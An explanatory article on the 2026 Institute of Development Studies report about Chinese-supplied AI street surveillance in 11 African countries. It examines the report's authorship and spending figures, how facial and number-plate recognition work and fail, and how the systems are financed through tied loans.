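# AI surveillance by 11 African governments: the 2026 Institute of Development Studies report

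## What is the report, and who wrote it?

*Smart city surveillance in Africa* is a study of the street cameras, recognition software and control rooms that 11 African governments use to watch public places. The Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a research institute in Brighton, England, that partners with the University of Sussex, published it on 12 March 2026 with the subtitle "Mapping Chinese AI Surveillance Across 11 Countries". The countries are Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Each has its own chapter, and the researchers drew on experience of their own countries for these chapters.

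The authors come from the African Digital Rights Network, a group of 50 activists, analysts and academics from 20 African countries who study digital citizenship, surveillance and disinformation. IDS convenes the network, according to the institute's press release, which the news agency Inter Press Service (IPS) ran as *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Wairagala Wakabi and Tony Roberts edited the report. Wakabi heads the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a research and advocacy organisation in Kampala, Uganda. Roberts co-founded the network and was a research fellow at IDS for years. The press release describes Roberts as an independent researcher, though some press coverage still uses the older title. Open Society, the philanthropic organisation that the financier George Soros founded, funded the report, according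 to the trade news site Biometric Update in *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.

The press release lists the 11 countries without giving a rule for choosing them. They are not the only African states with such systems: Mutuma (2025), in *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa*, gives an estimate of at least 14. Nor are they simply the biggest buyers. In an earlier press release, *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), IDS put the spending of Ghana and Morocco on Chinese systems of this kind at over $250 million each. That is more than the $219 million that the 2026 researchers found for Kenya, their third largest buyer, yet neither Ghana nor Morocco is among the 11. (The two counts do not quite fit together. The 2023 release had Zambia above $250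 million as well, which would put Zambia ahead of Kenya.)

For an earlier study by the network, *Surveillance Law in Africa* (2021), Roberts, Mohamed Ali and colleagues wanted a spread of regions and languages, included countries that mattered to their funder, and settled on those for which they could find qualified legal scholars within the time and budget. The 11 countries in the 2026 report may have been chosen in a similar way. If so, they are a collection of cases rather than a representative sample of the continent, and a phrase like "third largest buyer" means only third largest among the 11.

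### The main terms

A safe city system is a package of networked street cameras, recognition software and a control room, which companies sell to governments for policing and traffic management. The IDS researchers also call this package a "smart city", although that term can cover projects with no police use, such as planning bus routes. The two most important kinds of software are facial recognition and automatic number plate recognition (ANPR). Facial recognition converts an image of a face into numbers and compares them with those of stored faces. ANPR reads vehicle plates from camera images and logs the place and time. The results go to the control room, where police or security staff can see camera feeds, alerts and databases. A typical African purchase includes 2,000 to 5,000 cameras, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes.

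In their 2021 review, Roberts and colleagues defined state surveillance as anything a state or its agents do to watch, listen to or record people in order to follow their movements, activities or communications. Targeted surveillance is the monitoring of named suspects, ideally after a judge has agreed that there are grounds for it. Mass surveillance is the monitoring of everyone in a place, whether or not they are suspected of anything. The 2026 report's editors accept that targeted surveillance can be right. In the press release, Roberts says that watching terrorists and the worst criminals by digital means "can be justified in the public interest", but objects to thousands of cameras trained on everybody.

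In practice, this distinction is hard to maintain with a camera network. Police may be looking for one wanted person, but the software can find that person only by scanning every face that goes past. So a government can truthfully say its system has a targeted aim, even though it collects data on a whole city.

Repurposing means using a system for something other than what a government bought it for. A city might install license plate readers to manage traffic, and the police might later use the same log to work out who drove to a demonstration. Repurposing is hard for outsiders to detect, partly because it requires no new equipment. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the chapter on Algeria, observed that systems introduced as smart city projects had often become the main tools of the security forces, according to *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026) by the law firm CMS.

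### What the researchers found

The researchers estimate that the 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion on AI surveillance systems. Chinese companies had supplied equipment to all 11, Nyabiage reported in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei*; firms from South Korea, Israel, the US and elsewhere also sell in Africa, but on a smaller scale. Almost none of the countries has a law specifically on public cameras, facial recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update, and none assessed the risks to human rights before going ahead, according to CMS. The researchers found "no compelling evidence" that the cameras had reduced crime or terrorism, but they did find governments using the systems to monitor political opponents, journalists and peaceful protesters. In their view, surveillance on this scale fails the usual three-part test in human rights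 law, which requires any interference with privacy to be legal, necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. They also describe a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or protest because they fear being watched.

### How they worked

The researchers worked at least partly from public records. IPS notes that they had no spending figures for two of the 11 countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine. They also had court records, and CMS reports that few of the prosecutions in them relied on surveillance footage. The network had worked in a similar way before. Its 2021 review was entirely desk-based, partly because of the pandemic, and drew on laws and secondary sources. For the 2023 study of suppliers, the researchers collected procurement notices, export licence data, company press releases, academic articles and news reports.

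It is much harder to learn what happens inside a command centre. Wakabi told the civil society alliance CIVICUS in an interview, *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, that the public, civil society and even parliaments rarely know how the systems operate, how operators store the data or who has access to it. Researchers outside government can establish that a contract exists, and perhaps where the cameras stand, but they would normally need a leak, a court case or an admission to show that an officer used a particular camera to find a particular critic.

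The published evidence differs by country. According to the press release, government critics in Zimbabwe fear that facial recognition is being used to target them, but their fear is only indirect evidence of targeting. In Mozambique, the finding is that cameras stand in places where the opposition is strong. Anyone can in principle check where the cameras are, but the motive for putting them there is an inference, and opposition strongholds may also be crowded urban districts where police would want cameras anyway. On Algeria, Jouini acknowledges that it is not always possible to confirm that an arrest came from a camera, and argues that the possibility alone keeps people off the streets.

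Roberts told the magazine *Jeune Afrique*, in remarks that ADF Magazine repeats, that governments present these projects as a way to fight crime or ease traffic, "but in no country have we observed any effort to measure their effectiveness". This is a serious criticism of governments that have spent so much, but the lack of observed evaluations does not show that the cameras fail.

### Earlier work by the network

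The 2026 report is the latest in a series. The Global Challenges Research Fund, a British government research fund, paid to create the network, which had members in seven African countries in 2021. That year's review of surveillance law covered Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Sudan. Each country author answered the same 12 questions, and the team then measured the answers against nine principles from international and African human rights documents, such as prior approval by a judge and notification of the person under surveillance. The researchers had originally planned to compare African laws with those of Europe, the UK and the US, but they dropped the plan, partly because they thought British and American law allowed mass surveillance and so made a poor standard.

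Roberts and colleagues found that states violated privacy rights in all six countries, but found no case of a state employee being prosecuted for illegitimate surveillance. They reported that activists feared "a slow descent into digital authoritarianism", meaning a government's use of digital technology to monitor, repress or manipulate its population and keep power. They also noted that governments were investing heavily in cameras, number plate readers and facial recognition, but nobody had systematically documented which companies sold what to whom.

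*Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa*, by Roberts, Gitahi and 10 colleagues (2023), covers Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia. It sorts the trade into five types: interception of internet traffic, interception of mobile phones, monitoring of social media, biometric identification, and safe city systems. According to the institute's 2023 press release, Chinese companies dominated the surveillance of public spaces, American and British firms led in social media surveillance, and Germany, Italy and Israel were the major exporters of software for hacking phones. Malawi was the only one of the five countries that had turned down a Chinese safe city package.

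A study of street cameras will find mostly Chinese suppliers, because Chinese companies are strongest in that part of the market. If the network had put the same effort into studying spyware in the same 11 countries, it would probably have found quite different suppliers. The 2026 report therefore supports the claim that Chinese firms dominate the surveillance of public space in those countries, but not the broader claim that digital surveillance in Africa is mainly a Chinese business, which a hurried reader might take from the subtitle.

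The third publication, *Digital Surveillance in Africa* (Roberts and Mare, 2025), is a book with chapters on Ghana, Egypt, Zambia, Malawi, Kenya and Nigeria, and one on suppliers. Admire Mare is a professor of communication at the University of Johannesburg. Together, the law review, the supplier study and the book had already covered five of the 11 countries in the 2026 report: Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Zambia. Algeria, Mauritius, Mozambique, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe are new to the series, so the authors had less earlier work by the network to build on for those countries.

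### Researchers who also campaign

Many of the network's members do research and also campaign for digital rights. The contributors to the 2025 book include university lecturers, a technology lawyer, a journalist at *Computer Weekly*, a human rights lawyer who had led programmes at the free speech organisation Article 19, and a Zambian whom the book describes as an "activist, researcher, artist, and media practitioner". Their funders have similar interests. Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation, paid for the law review and supported *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa*.

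The authors are also open about what they want. The 2023 study came with a call to abolish surveillance technologies that violate rights and to stop funding mass surveillance. The 2026 recommendations are milder and are mainly for specific laws and independent oversight. In the CIVICUS interview, Wakabi also asked donors to help pay for independent monitoring and advocacy in Africa, work that CIPESA itself does.

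The writers' campaigning should count very little against findings that another researcher can check, such as the value of a contract, the name of a supplier or the absence of a statute. Local campaigners may also hear things that a visiting academic would not, because people who think the police are following them are more likely to confide in an organisation they already know.

The authors' commitments can influence their conclusions more where the evidence is thin and needs interpretation. The press release, for example, describes governments as introducing the cameras "under the pretence" of preventing terrorism or crime. That is a claim about motive, which neither a contract nor a map of cameras can establish alone. When CIVICUS asked whether the systems were achieving their stated purpose, Wakabi answered "No", because there was no compelling evidence that they had. Strictly, that reason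 supports only the conclusion that nobody knows. The 2021 review similarly calls all surveillance a violation of privacy rights, whereas human rights lawyers would more often call it an interference, which becomes a violation only if the state cannot justify it.

This suggests giving more weight to what the authors documented than to what they concluded about intentions, and looking for other evidence where the two diverge. It doesn't suggest that they invented anything. The governments and vendors have at least as strong an interest in the answer, and if Roberts is right about the missing evaluations, they have put forward no measurements of their own.

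## How was the $2 billion figure reached, and what does it leave out?

The $2 billion is the total spending the researchers found for nine of the 11 countries. They found no figures for Algeria or Rwanda. *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026) lists the report's national figures and the number of "smart" cameras in each country as of 2025. The last column below divides each country's spending by its number of cameras. The result is not the price of a camera, because the money also pays for control rooms, software and networks.

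| Country | Reported spending ($ million) | Smart cameras | Spending per camera ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | 110,000 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | 131,000 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 | 334,000 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | 327,000 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | no figure | – |
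| Algeria | no figure | 5,000 | – |
| Rwanda | no figure | 849 | – |
| **Total** | **1,926** | **35,542** | |

The three largest buyers account for $1,145 million, and all nine for $1,926 million. The press release's "at least US$2 billion" is therefore slightly rounded up, and the "nearly $2 billion" Roberts gave *Jeune Afrique* is closer. Ozibo and *Nigeria leads Africa in $2.1 Billion AI surveillance spending* (Ijeoma, 2026) both give a total of $2.1 billion, $174 million more than the sum of the listed figures. The researchers put Nigeria's spending at "over" $470 million, but it would have to be well above that to close the gap.

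The researchers also say that the countries have spent an average of $240 million each. This can't be an average over all 11 countries, since the total would then be $2.64 billion. Nine countries at that average would total $2.16 billion, which is near Ozibo's total, but the nine listed figures average $214 million. Without Zimbabwe, the other eight average $239.5 million, which is the closest match. Perhaps someone calculated the average before adding Zimbabwe's $10 million and later multiplied it by nine, though this is a guess.

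These discrepancies are small, and whether the total is $1.9 billion or $2.1 billion makes little difference to the researchers' argument. The figures for Nigeria and Mauritius matter more because they make up 48% of the total, so if either one doesn't measure what it appears to, the total doesn't either.

### Why the researchers call it a minimum

In a footnote to the press release that IPS ran, the researchers give four reasons why the real total is "certainly higher":

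1. Governments often keep surveillance spending secret.
2. No figures were available for two of the 11 countries.
3. The public accounts for the other nine were incomplete.
4. The study covered only 11 of Africa's 55 countries.

The fourth reason shows that Africa as a whole has spent more than these 11 countries have, but not that the figure for the 11 is too low.

The second omission can be roughly estimated. The eight countries with both a cost and a camera count spent an average of about $65,000 per camera. At that rate, the 5,849 cameras in Algeria and Rwanda would have cost around $380 million, raising the total to about $2.3 billion. But the rate varies so much between countries that the actual cost could be a fraction of $380 million or several times as much.

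Egypt may be an example of the third. It has the second most cameras in the table but the second lowest spending, at under $10,000 per camera. The published figures do not show whether Egypt bought little besides the cameras or whether much of its spending is missing from the public record.

In the interview that CIPESA also carries, Wakabi calls the sums for Nigeria, Mauritius and Kenya the "largest known investments". The ranking covers only known spending, so a government that publishes its contracts can rank above one that has spent more but hides its contracts.

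### What could make the figure too high

The footnote describes the total as "expenditure on facial recognition and car tracking technologies". It is a true minimum only if each national figure is money that a government has already paid for those technologies, but there are reasons to doubt both that all the money has been paid and that all of it was for those technologies.

The press release describes the money as "spent to date", but according to ADF Magazine, Roberts spoke to *Jeune Afrique* of "surveillance-related contracts". A contract's value is what a government has agreed to pay. The government may pay less if it cancels part of the work or falls behind, or more if it borrows the money and owes interest.

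The contracts also differ in what they include. Senegal's spending per camera is about 35 times Egypt's, a gap far too wide for camera prices to explain, so some of these sums must include a good deal of other equipment. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* (Jili, 2022) describes how Kenya's government hired Chinese firms such as Huawei to build smart city systems along with cloud computing and AI surveillance. A data centre built under such a deal might hold tax records as well as police video. It is unclear whether Kenya's $219 million includes any costs of this kind.

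Some of the $2 billion may have gone to suppliers outside China. The press release mentions the figure in a sentence about payments to Chinese companies, so readers could easily assume those companies received all of it, but the footnote does not name any supplier country. Ozibo reports that South Korea and Russia each supplied three of the 11 countries and the United Arab Emirates two, while the US, Israel, France, Spain, Iran and Japan each supplied one. Egypt had adopted a safe city package from the American company Honeywell by 2023, according to the Institute of Development Studies. The Chinese share is probably still very large, since Chinese firms had major roles in Nigeria and Mauritius, but nobody has published a breakdown of the $2 billion by supplier.

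### Nigeria's $470 million

Nigeria's figure appears to be mostly or entirely the value of one old contract. Onyeagoro (2026), in *Nigeria Emerges as Africa’s Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology*, attributes the figure to the National Public Security Communication System, a $470 million federal project announced in 2010. The Chinese firms ZTE and Hikvision were among the contractors. The federal government paid 15%, and the China Eximbank, a state bank that finances Chinese exports, lent the remaining 85%, or about $399 million. Ijeoma also describes the project and gives the same split.

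Onyeagoro reports that several of the project's systems had gone offline or fallen into disrepair by 2013, and there were allegations of mismanagement and possible misappropriation of funds. *Nigeria Probes US$460M Abuja Camera Scheme* (Diarra, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nigeria's House of Representatives was investigating a $460 million police camera network for Abuja. This is probably the same project, since the sums are so close.

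If so, some common descriptions of the $470 million are misleading. ADF Magazine's *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans' Freedoms* (2026) dates the purchase to 2025, but that is more likely the year of the camera counts. The press release says the money was spent on facial recognition and number plate recognition, but the 2010 project also included video conferencing for the police, and most of the progress that made facial recognition usable on street footage came after 2013. A 2010 contract also predates the period of "between 5 and 10 years" that the researchers say the countries have had smart surveillance in place.

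It is also unclear which project the table's 10,000 cameras belong to. Ijeoma places them in the federal system, in cities such as Lagos and Abuja. But Onyeagoro describes a Lagos State programme that installed about 13,000 cameras from 2016 and added 10,000 high-definition cameras with facial recognition in 2019. The matching number may be a coincidence, or the table may pair the cost of a federal project with cameras that a state government bought years later, which would make the figure of $47,000 per camera meaningless.

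It would also mean that Nigeria's total omits what Lagos State paid, and probably what Oyo State paid for its own system from Huawei and Hikvision. The $470 million could therefore be more than Nigeria has spent on working AI surveillance, but less than its governments have spent on all street cameras.

More spending may follow. Ijeoma reports that on 19 March 2026, a week after IDS published the report, the Nigerian defence ministry signed a $190 million memorandum of understanding with the British company MARSS for a national security network that uses AI. It would not clearly belong in the count even if it had been signed earlier, because a memorandum is usually less binding than a contract and this one is for defence rather than city policing.

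### Mauritius's $456 million

Mauritius has about 1.3 million people, so its $456 million comes to roughly $350 per person, compared with about $2 in Nigeria. Kasenally (2022) recounts in *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius?* that the Mauritian government launched its Safe City project in 2019 with Huawei equipment and Chinese funding.

The project includes more than cameras. Mauritius Telecom's *About Safe City* lists a command system with video conferencing, high-definition cameras and video storage, checkpoints for traffic surveillance, mobile terminals for a 4G network, and cloud data centres. Huawei designed these parts to work together. Its *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven* describes a single pool of data that combines video, still images, voice and structured records, such as database entries.

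How much of this counts as surveillance spending is debatable. A 4G network that lets police officers talk to each other is ordinary emergency equipment, but it can also carry live video from the street, and the data centres make it possible to search recordings from thousands of cameras. A total could reasonably include everything or only the cameras and recognition software, and the two figures would be very different.

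The press release counts Mauritius's $456 million as spent, but the sum reportedly covers 20 years. If the payments are equal, at about $23 million a year, Mauritius would have paid about $160 million in the seven years since 2019 and would still owe nearly $300 million. Alternatively, the state may have borrowed the money and paid the supplier at the start, with 20 years to repay the loan. In that case, the equipment would already be paid for, but taxpayers would still owe the debt.

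Either possibility is consistent with a commitment of $456 million, but that figure is hard to compare with Nigeria's, which seems to be the price of a project that partly stopped working within three years. A 20-year sum may include maintenance and replacements that Nigeria's does not.

### The 2023 estimate of $1 billion a year

The institute's earlier estimate looks much larger. In 2023, it estimated that the five countries in its supplier study, including Nigeria and Zambia, together spent $1 billion a year on surveillance. At that rate, the five would spend more in two years than the researchers found for 11 countries over a much longer period.

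The two estimates measure different things, since *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* covered four types of technology besides safe city systems. Nigeria bought every major technology the researchers studied and had contracts with leading suppliers in the US, China, the EU, the UK and Israel, according to a separate press release from the Institute of Development Studies.

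Nigeria shows how much difference this makes. In African Liberty's *African Governments Spend Too Much On Surveillance Tech for the Wrong Reasons*, an article on their findings, the researchers put Nigeria's known surveillance contracts between 2013 and 2022 at $2.7 billion or more, which exceeds the 2026 report's total for all 11 countries. If the $470 million is the 2010 contract, it falls outside those years, so the two Nigerian figures may not overlap at all. Street cameras seem to be a fairly small part of Nigeria's surveillance spending.

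The Zambia mismatch is harder to explain, because the 2023 figure of over $250 million and the 2026 figure of $210 million are both for safe city systems. Cumulative spending cannot fall, so the researchers must have changed what they counted, found better records or used a different exchange rate. The difference of at least $40 million gives some idea of how uncertain the other national figures may be.

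### A $10 billion market?

Roberts told *Jeune Afrique* that the market across Africa "could reach $10 billion". This figure may simply be $2 billion multiplied by five, since the 11 countries are a fifth of the 55 in the researchers' footnote. That would be a fair estimate if the other 44 countries were buying as much on average as the 11, but the researchers studied countries already known to have such systems.

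Counts of the countries with Chinese systems suggest a lower figure. Shinn (2026), in *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa*, repeats a count of at least 26 countries, which includes planned or stalled projects. Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, counts 16 governments that use surveillance technology from Huawei alone. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists only nine countries, but it is clearly incomplete because it omits Nigeria.

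If all 26 countries had spent the $214 million average of the nine in the table, the total would be about $5.6 billion. That is probably too high, because some of the remaining buyers are small. Guinea's new system, for 324 sites in eight cities, costs $56 million. The total would be about $3.5 billion if Ghana and Morocco had spent $250 million each, Algeria and Rwanda together had spent the $380 million estimated above, and the other 13 countries had each signed a deal the size of Guinea's.

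Both estimates leave out countries that bought only from non-Chinese suppliers, and both rest on the same doubtful national figures as the original $2 billion. Roberts said only that the market "could reach" $10 billion, and future purchases, maintenance and replacements might eventually bring it there. Between $3 billion and $6 billion is a more plausible estimate of what African governments have committed so far.

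## How does a camera network identify and follow a person?

A camera network identifies people by comparing their faces with stored ones, and it can follow them if it also stores the time and place of each match. Each comparison gives only a similarity score, so someone has to decide how high a score counts as a match. That choice largely determines how many wanted people the police find and how many innocent people they stop.

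### From a face to an alert

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of facial recognition. One of its scientists, Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes the core of the process (steps 2 to 5 below):

1. A camera films the street and sends the video to a server.
2. Software finds the faces in the picture and aligns them. With video, it can follow a face over many frames and pick the clearest ones.
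3. A neural network converts each face into a template, which is a list of numbers. Its training makes it give similar numbers to two photos of the same person, even if the lighting or expression differs.
4. The software compares the new template with stored ones and calculates a similarity score for each pair. The stored templates may come from a watchlist, which is the set of faces the police are looking for, or from a national identity database.
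5. If a score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner, the software reports a match.
6. An alert appears in the command centre, where an operator can compare the two images and send officers.
7. The system stores the video, and perhaps also the templates and a log of matches.

Developers score the similarity of two photos on different scales, so a threshold that suits one product may be meaningless for another. The score is also not a probability, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the photos show the same person.

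### Checking one person and searching a crowd

At an automatic passport gate, software compares the traveller's face only with the photo in the passport. Software that analyses street camera footage compares each passing face with every photo on a watchlist, so it has many more chances to make a mistake.

If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *f* and the list has *N* people, a passer-by who is not on the list has a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* chance of at least one false match, or roughly *N* × *f* when that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software that makes one false match per million comparisons. Each visitor who is not on the list has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 such visitors a day would produce about five false alarms.

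With the same software and a national register of 10 million faces, each search would produce about 10 false matches. Searching a whole register for every passer-by would therefore require a much stricter threshold. (The formula is too pessimistic for some algorithms, whose false alarm rates hardly rise as the list grows.)

Police investigating a crime often search without a threshold. They submit one image of a suspect and ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces. This always produces candidates, so if the suspect is not in the database, every candidate is the wrong person, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) points out.

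### What the threshold does

A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but causes the system to miss more wanted people. The following example uses a hypothetical city.

Suppose a city has 5,000 cameras and each films 2,000 faces a day, so the software runs 10 million searches a day. It gives a false alert in 0.1% of them, or 10,000 a day. If 100 wanted people pass the cameras that day and the system catches 90, fewer than 1% of the 10,090 alerts are right. The software could be "99.9% accurate" in one sense and still be wrong in almost every alert, because almost nobody who walks past is wanted.

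The table shows how this might change with stricter thresholds. The numbers of people caught are again invented.

| Threshold | False alerts per search | False alerts per day | Wanted people caught, out of 100 | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Stricter | 0.001% | 100 | 80 | 44% |
| Very strict | 0.0001% | 10 | 60 | 86% |

Whether a product can achieve such a good trade-off depends on the software, the pictures and the size of the watchlist. At one false match per million comparisons, the 0.1% in the first row corresponds to a watchlist of 1,000 people, and adding another 1,000 would double the false alerts.

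Checking 10,000 alerts at a minute each would take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Careful checks might make even the loose setting workable, but operators would reject about 111 alerts for each correct one, and people are not very good at comparing strangers' faces. Grother reports that software is far better at this than humans, especially humans who are tired, untrained or short of time. This casts some doubt on the view in *Safety and regulating risks* (Roberts, 2023) that a human who can override the system is a proven solution. Police in Michigan and New Jersey have arrested innocent people after face searches, even though humans were involved in the process.

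### How accurate is the software now?

The best software is extremely accurate on good photos. In 2024, an NEC algorithm missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found in NIST's test, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The biometrics company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its own errors in NIST's test with visa and border photos have since fallen by more than 40% in a year. Software also handles difficult photos better than it used to. In a demonstration, Grother placed a portrait from 2004 among photos of 12 million other people, and current algorithms found it using later pictures of the same person, including one with the head turned 90 degrees.

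NIST has also tested recognition in video of people on the move, who were mostly unaware of the cameras. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best algorithms from 2015 and 2024 on the same footage:

| Footage | People on the list | Missed, best of 2015 | Missed, best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
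| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Photojournalism | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because NIST allowed different numbers of false alarms. For the concourse, it allowed 10 in about 48 hours of footage. At that rate, 5,000 cameras running around the clock would produce about 25,000 false alerts a day. This is a rough estimate, since streets may be busier or quieter than the concourse, but it suggests that the 10,000 in the illustrative example is not absurdly high.

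These results show what the best software can do, which may be much better than what African police have. Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision were not among the eleven developers that entered the 2024 video test. An installed system may also run software several years old, and the table shows how much difference that can make.

Street cameras also rarely capture the images the software handles best. They are usually mounted high and film people from above, and those people may be moving, in shadow or partly hidden. Compressing the video to send or store it removes detail. Hom and colleagues used a long lens and cooperative subjects, and still found that recognition, though possible at 300 metres, was much less accurate at 650 metres and beyond.

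Bad images can cause the software to match people to the wrong photo as well as miss them. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score against a stranger's photo. Increasing the camera's distance from people or widening its view could therefore increase both kinds of error.

Old photos are another problem, particularly for identity registers. In one test, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI failed to identify 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photos were taken in their early teens, 10 years before the search.

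### Differences between groups

Most algorithms make more false matches for women than for men, and more for African and Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. The size of the gap depends on the algorithm. NIST estimates that one algorithm is about 4 times as likely to confuse two West African women as two Eastern European women, and another is about 60 times as likely.

One of Grother's examples is an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in 2023. It falsely matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, but only 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. The photos were good, so better cameras would not solve the problem. NIST attributes such gaps to training data with too little variety and to developers not training their software to equalise the rates.

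This matters more in Lagos than in a test on people from around the world, because almost everyone on the watchlist and on the street would be West African. The supplier may also have chosen its recommended threshold using faces from other populations. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese people, according to Grother, and a threshold that works well in Shenzhen could produce far more false alerts in Nigeria. If the false alert rate in the "stricter" row above were 10 times as high as expected, there would be 1,000 false alerts a day, and the share of alerts that are correct would fall from 44% to 7%.

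NIST recommends testing the system where it will operate and setting the threshold for the group with the most false alarms. Roberts observed that none of the 11 governments seemed to be measuring effectiveness, which suggests that such tests are rare.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that a system can miss a match because poor lighting leaves dark skin underexposed, or because a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person captures the face at an angle. Better lighting and camera placement can prevent many of these misses.

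### Number plates

Reading a number plate is simpler than recognising a face. The camera photographs the vehicle, often using infrared light at night, and software finds the plate and converts its characters into text. The software then checks that text against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. A match triggers an alert, but the system can log the plate, time and place even without one.

Number-plate recognition usually compares two strings of characters, so it does not need a similarity threshold like the one used for faces. But dirt can make an 8 look like a B, and a single wrong character may point to somebody else's car. Criminals can also copy plates. Even a correct reading identifies only the vehicle, and the driver may be a relative of the owner, an employee or a thief.

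A city can track many cars with relatively few plate readers, because cars keep to roads and often pass the same junctions and bridges. Ghana, which is not among the 11 countries, planned 50 plate readers at checkpoints alongside 8,400 cameras in the second phase of its system, according to Roberts.

### From sightings to a map of someone's movements

A single sighting reveals little, but if the system stores sightings, an analyst can select all those of one face or number plate, sort them by time and trace the route from camera to camera. A car that appears near one housing estate every evening and one office every morning probably belongs to someone who lives at the estate and works at the office. An unusual trip to a clinic or a political party's headquarters then stands out. The analyst can also look for people who repeatedly appear together.

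Police can search stored footage for someone they did not suspect when it was recorded. For example, they can take a photo from today's demonstration and look for the same face in last month's footage, if they have kept it. The researcher and journalist Heidi Swart told ADF that stored camera data can provide "an accurate map of a person's movements over time". The map's accuracy depends on how close together the cameras are and how often the software makes false matches, which place people where they never were.

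Links to other databases add names and further details. An identity register can connect an unknown face to a name and address. Vehicle records connect a plate to an owner, and a driver's licence provides another photo. SIM registration connects a name to a phone number, and the phone company's records may show whom the person called and roughly where the phone was when no camera was nearby. A search can also start with a critic's name, find a photo, and then find every camera that recorded a similar face.

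According to ADF Magazine, Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE call the central network that combines such data a "city brain", and software can instantly check camera footage against identity registers, licences and telephone records. The speed is plausible, but a fast search of a large register can still return the wrong person. Combining sources can reduce this problem. If a face search produces eight candidates and only one candidate's phone was near the camera, the police have a much better lead than the image alone. Combining sources also makes the system far more intrusive, and it requires reasonably complete databases that share a common key, such as an identity number. A contract for a "city brain" does not prove that a government has such databases.

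### Installed or switched on?

A camera that supports facial recognition may only record. Swart's remark that "you can enable it with facial recognition" describes what the equipment can do. Recognition takes much more computing power than recording, and it may need extra software licences and a better network connection. A city might run recognition only at stations and border posts, or only on saved footage after a serious crime.

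The count of about 35,500 smart cameras in 10 of the 11 countries does not show how many are used for facial recognition or how many faces the police are searching for. There is little public evidence on either. Useful evidence would include the number of video streams that a government has licensed for facial recognition, the size of its watchlists, and logs of searches and alerts. Purchase contracts might include the number of licensed streams, but watchlist sizes and logs are normally kept inside the command centre.

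Cameras without active recognition still carry some of the same risks. Police can later run recognition software on any footage they have kept, and a government can switch on live recognition without installing new cameras.

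## Who sells, finances and maintains the systems?

Chinese companies sell most of the systems, Chinese state banks lend much of the money, and the company that built a system often maintains it. Wakabi told CIVICUS that the suppliers typically offer cameras, software, data analysis, training and technical support as a package.

Hikvision often supplies the cameras, while Huawei or ZTE usually builds the command centre and the network. *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020) describes Hikvision and ZTE as partly state-owned. CSIS describes Huawei as state-owned too, but most other sources treat it as a private company.

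Huawei published a list of what it was supplying to Mauritius in 2018:

- 4,000 cameras at 2,000 sites, with storage for 30 days of video
- 75 road checkpoints with number plate recognition, and 150 traffic cameras
- a main command centre, a traffic centre and seven smaller command centres
- 45 radio base stations, 4,500 mobile terminals for police officers, and 500 terminals for vehicles and desks
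- data centres, and software for finding and repairing faults

A police force that buys all of this relies on one company for its cameras, its radios and the computers that store its evidence.

### A typical deal

Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives an example from the IDS researchers. The China Eximbank lends a government $250 million, on condition that it buys cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. This is a tied loan, meaning that the borrower must spend it on goods and services from the lender's country. Such a deal goes roughly as follows:

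1. A company or a ministry proposes a system.
2. The government signs a contract with the company.
3. The government borrows most of the price from the bank and pays the rest itself.
4. The company installs the system, trains the police and provides maintenance.
5. The government pays only interest for some years and then starts to repay the loan.

The example does not include an interest rate, but Nigeria's 2010 loan suggests realistic terms. China Eximbank lent 85% of ZTE's price at 2.5% interest over 20 years, and Nigeria did not have to repay any principal for the first seven years, according to *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer's credit*, an entry in AidData's database of Chinese lending. AidData is a research lab at the American university William & Mary.

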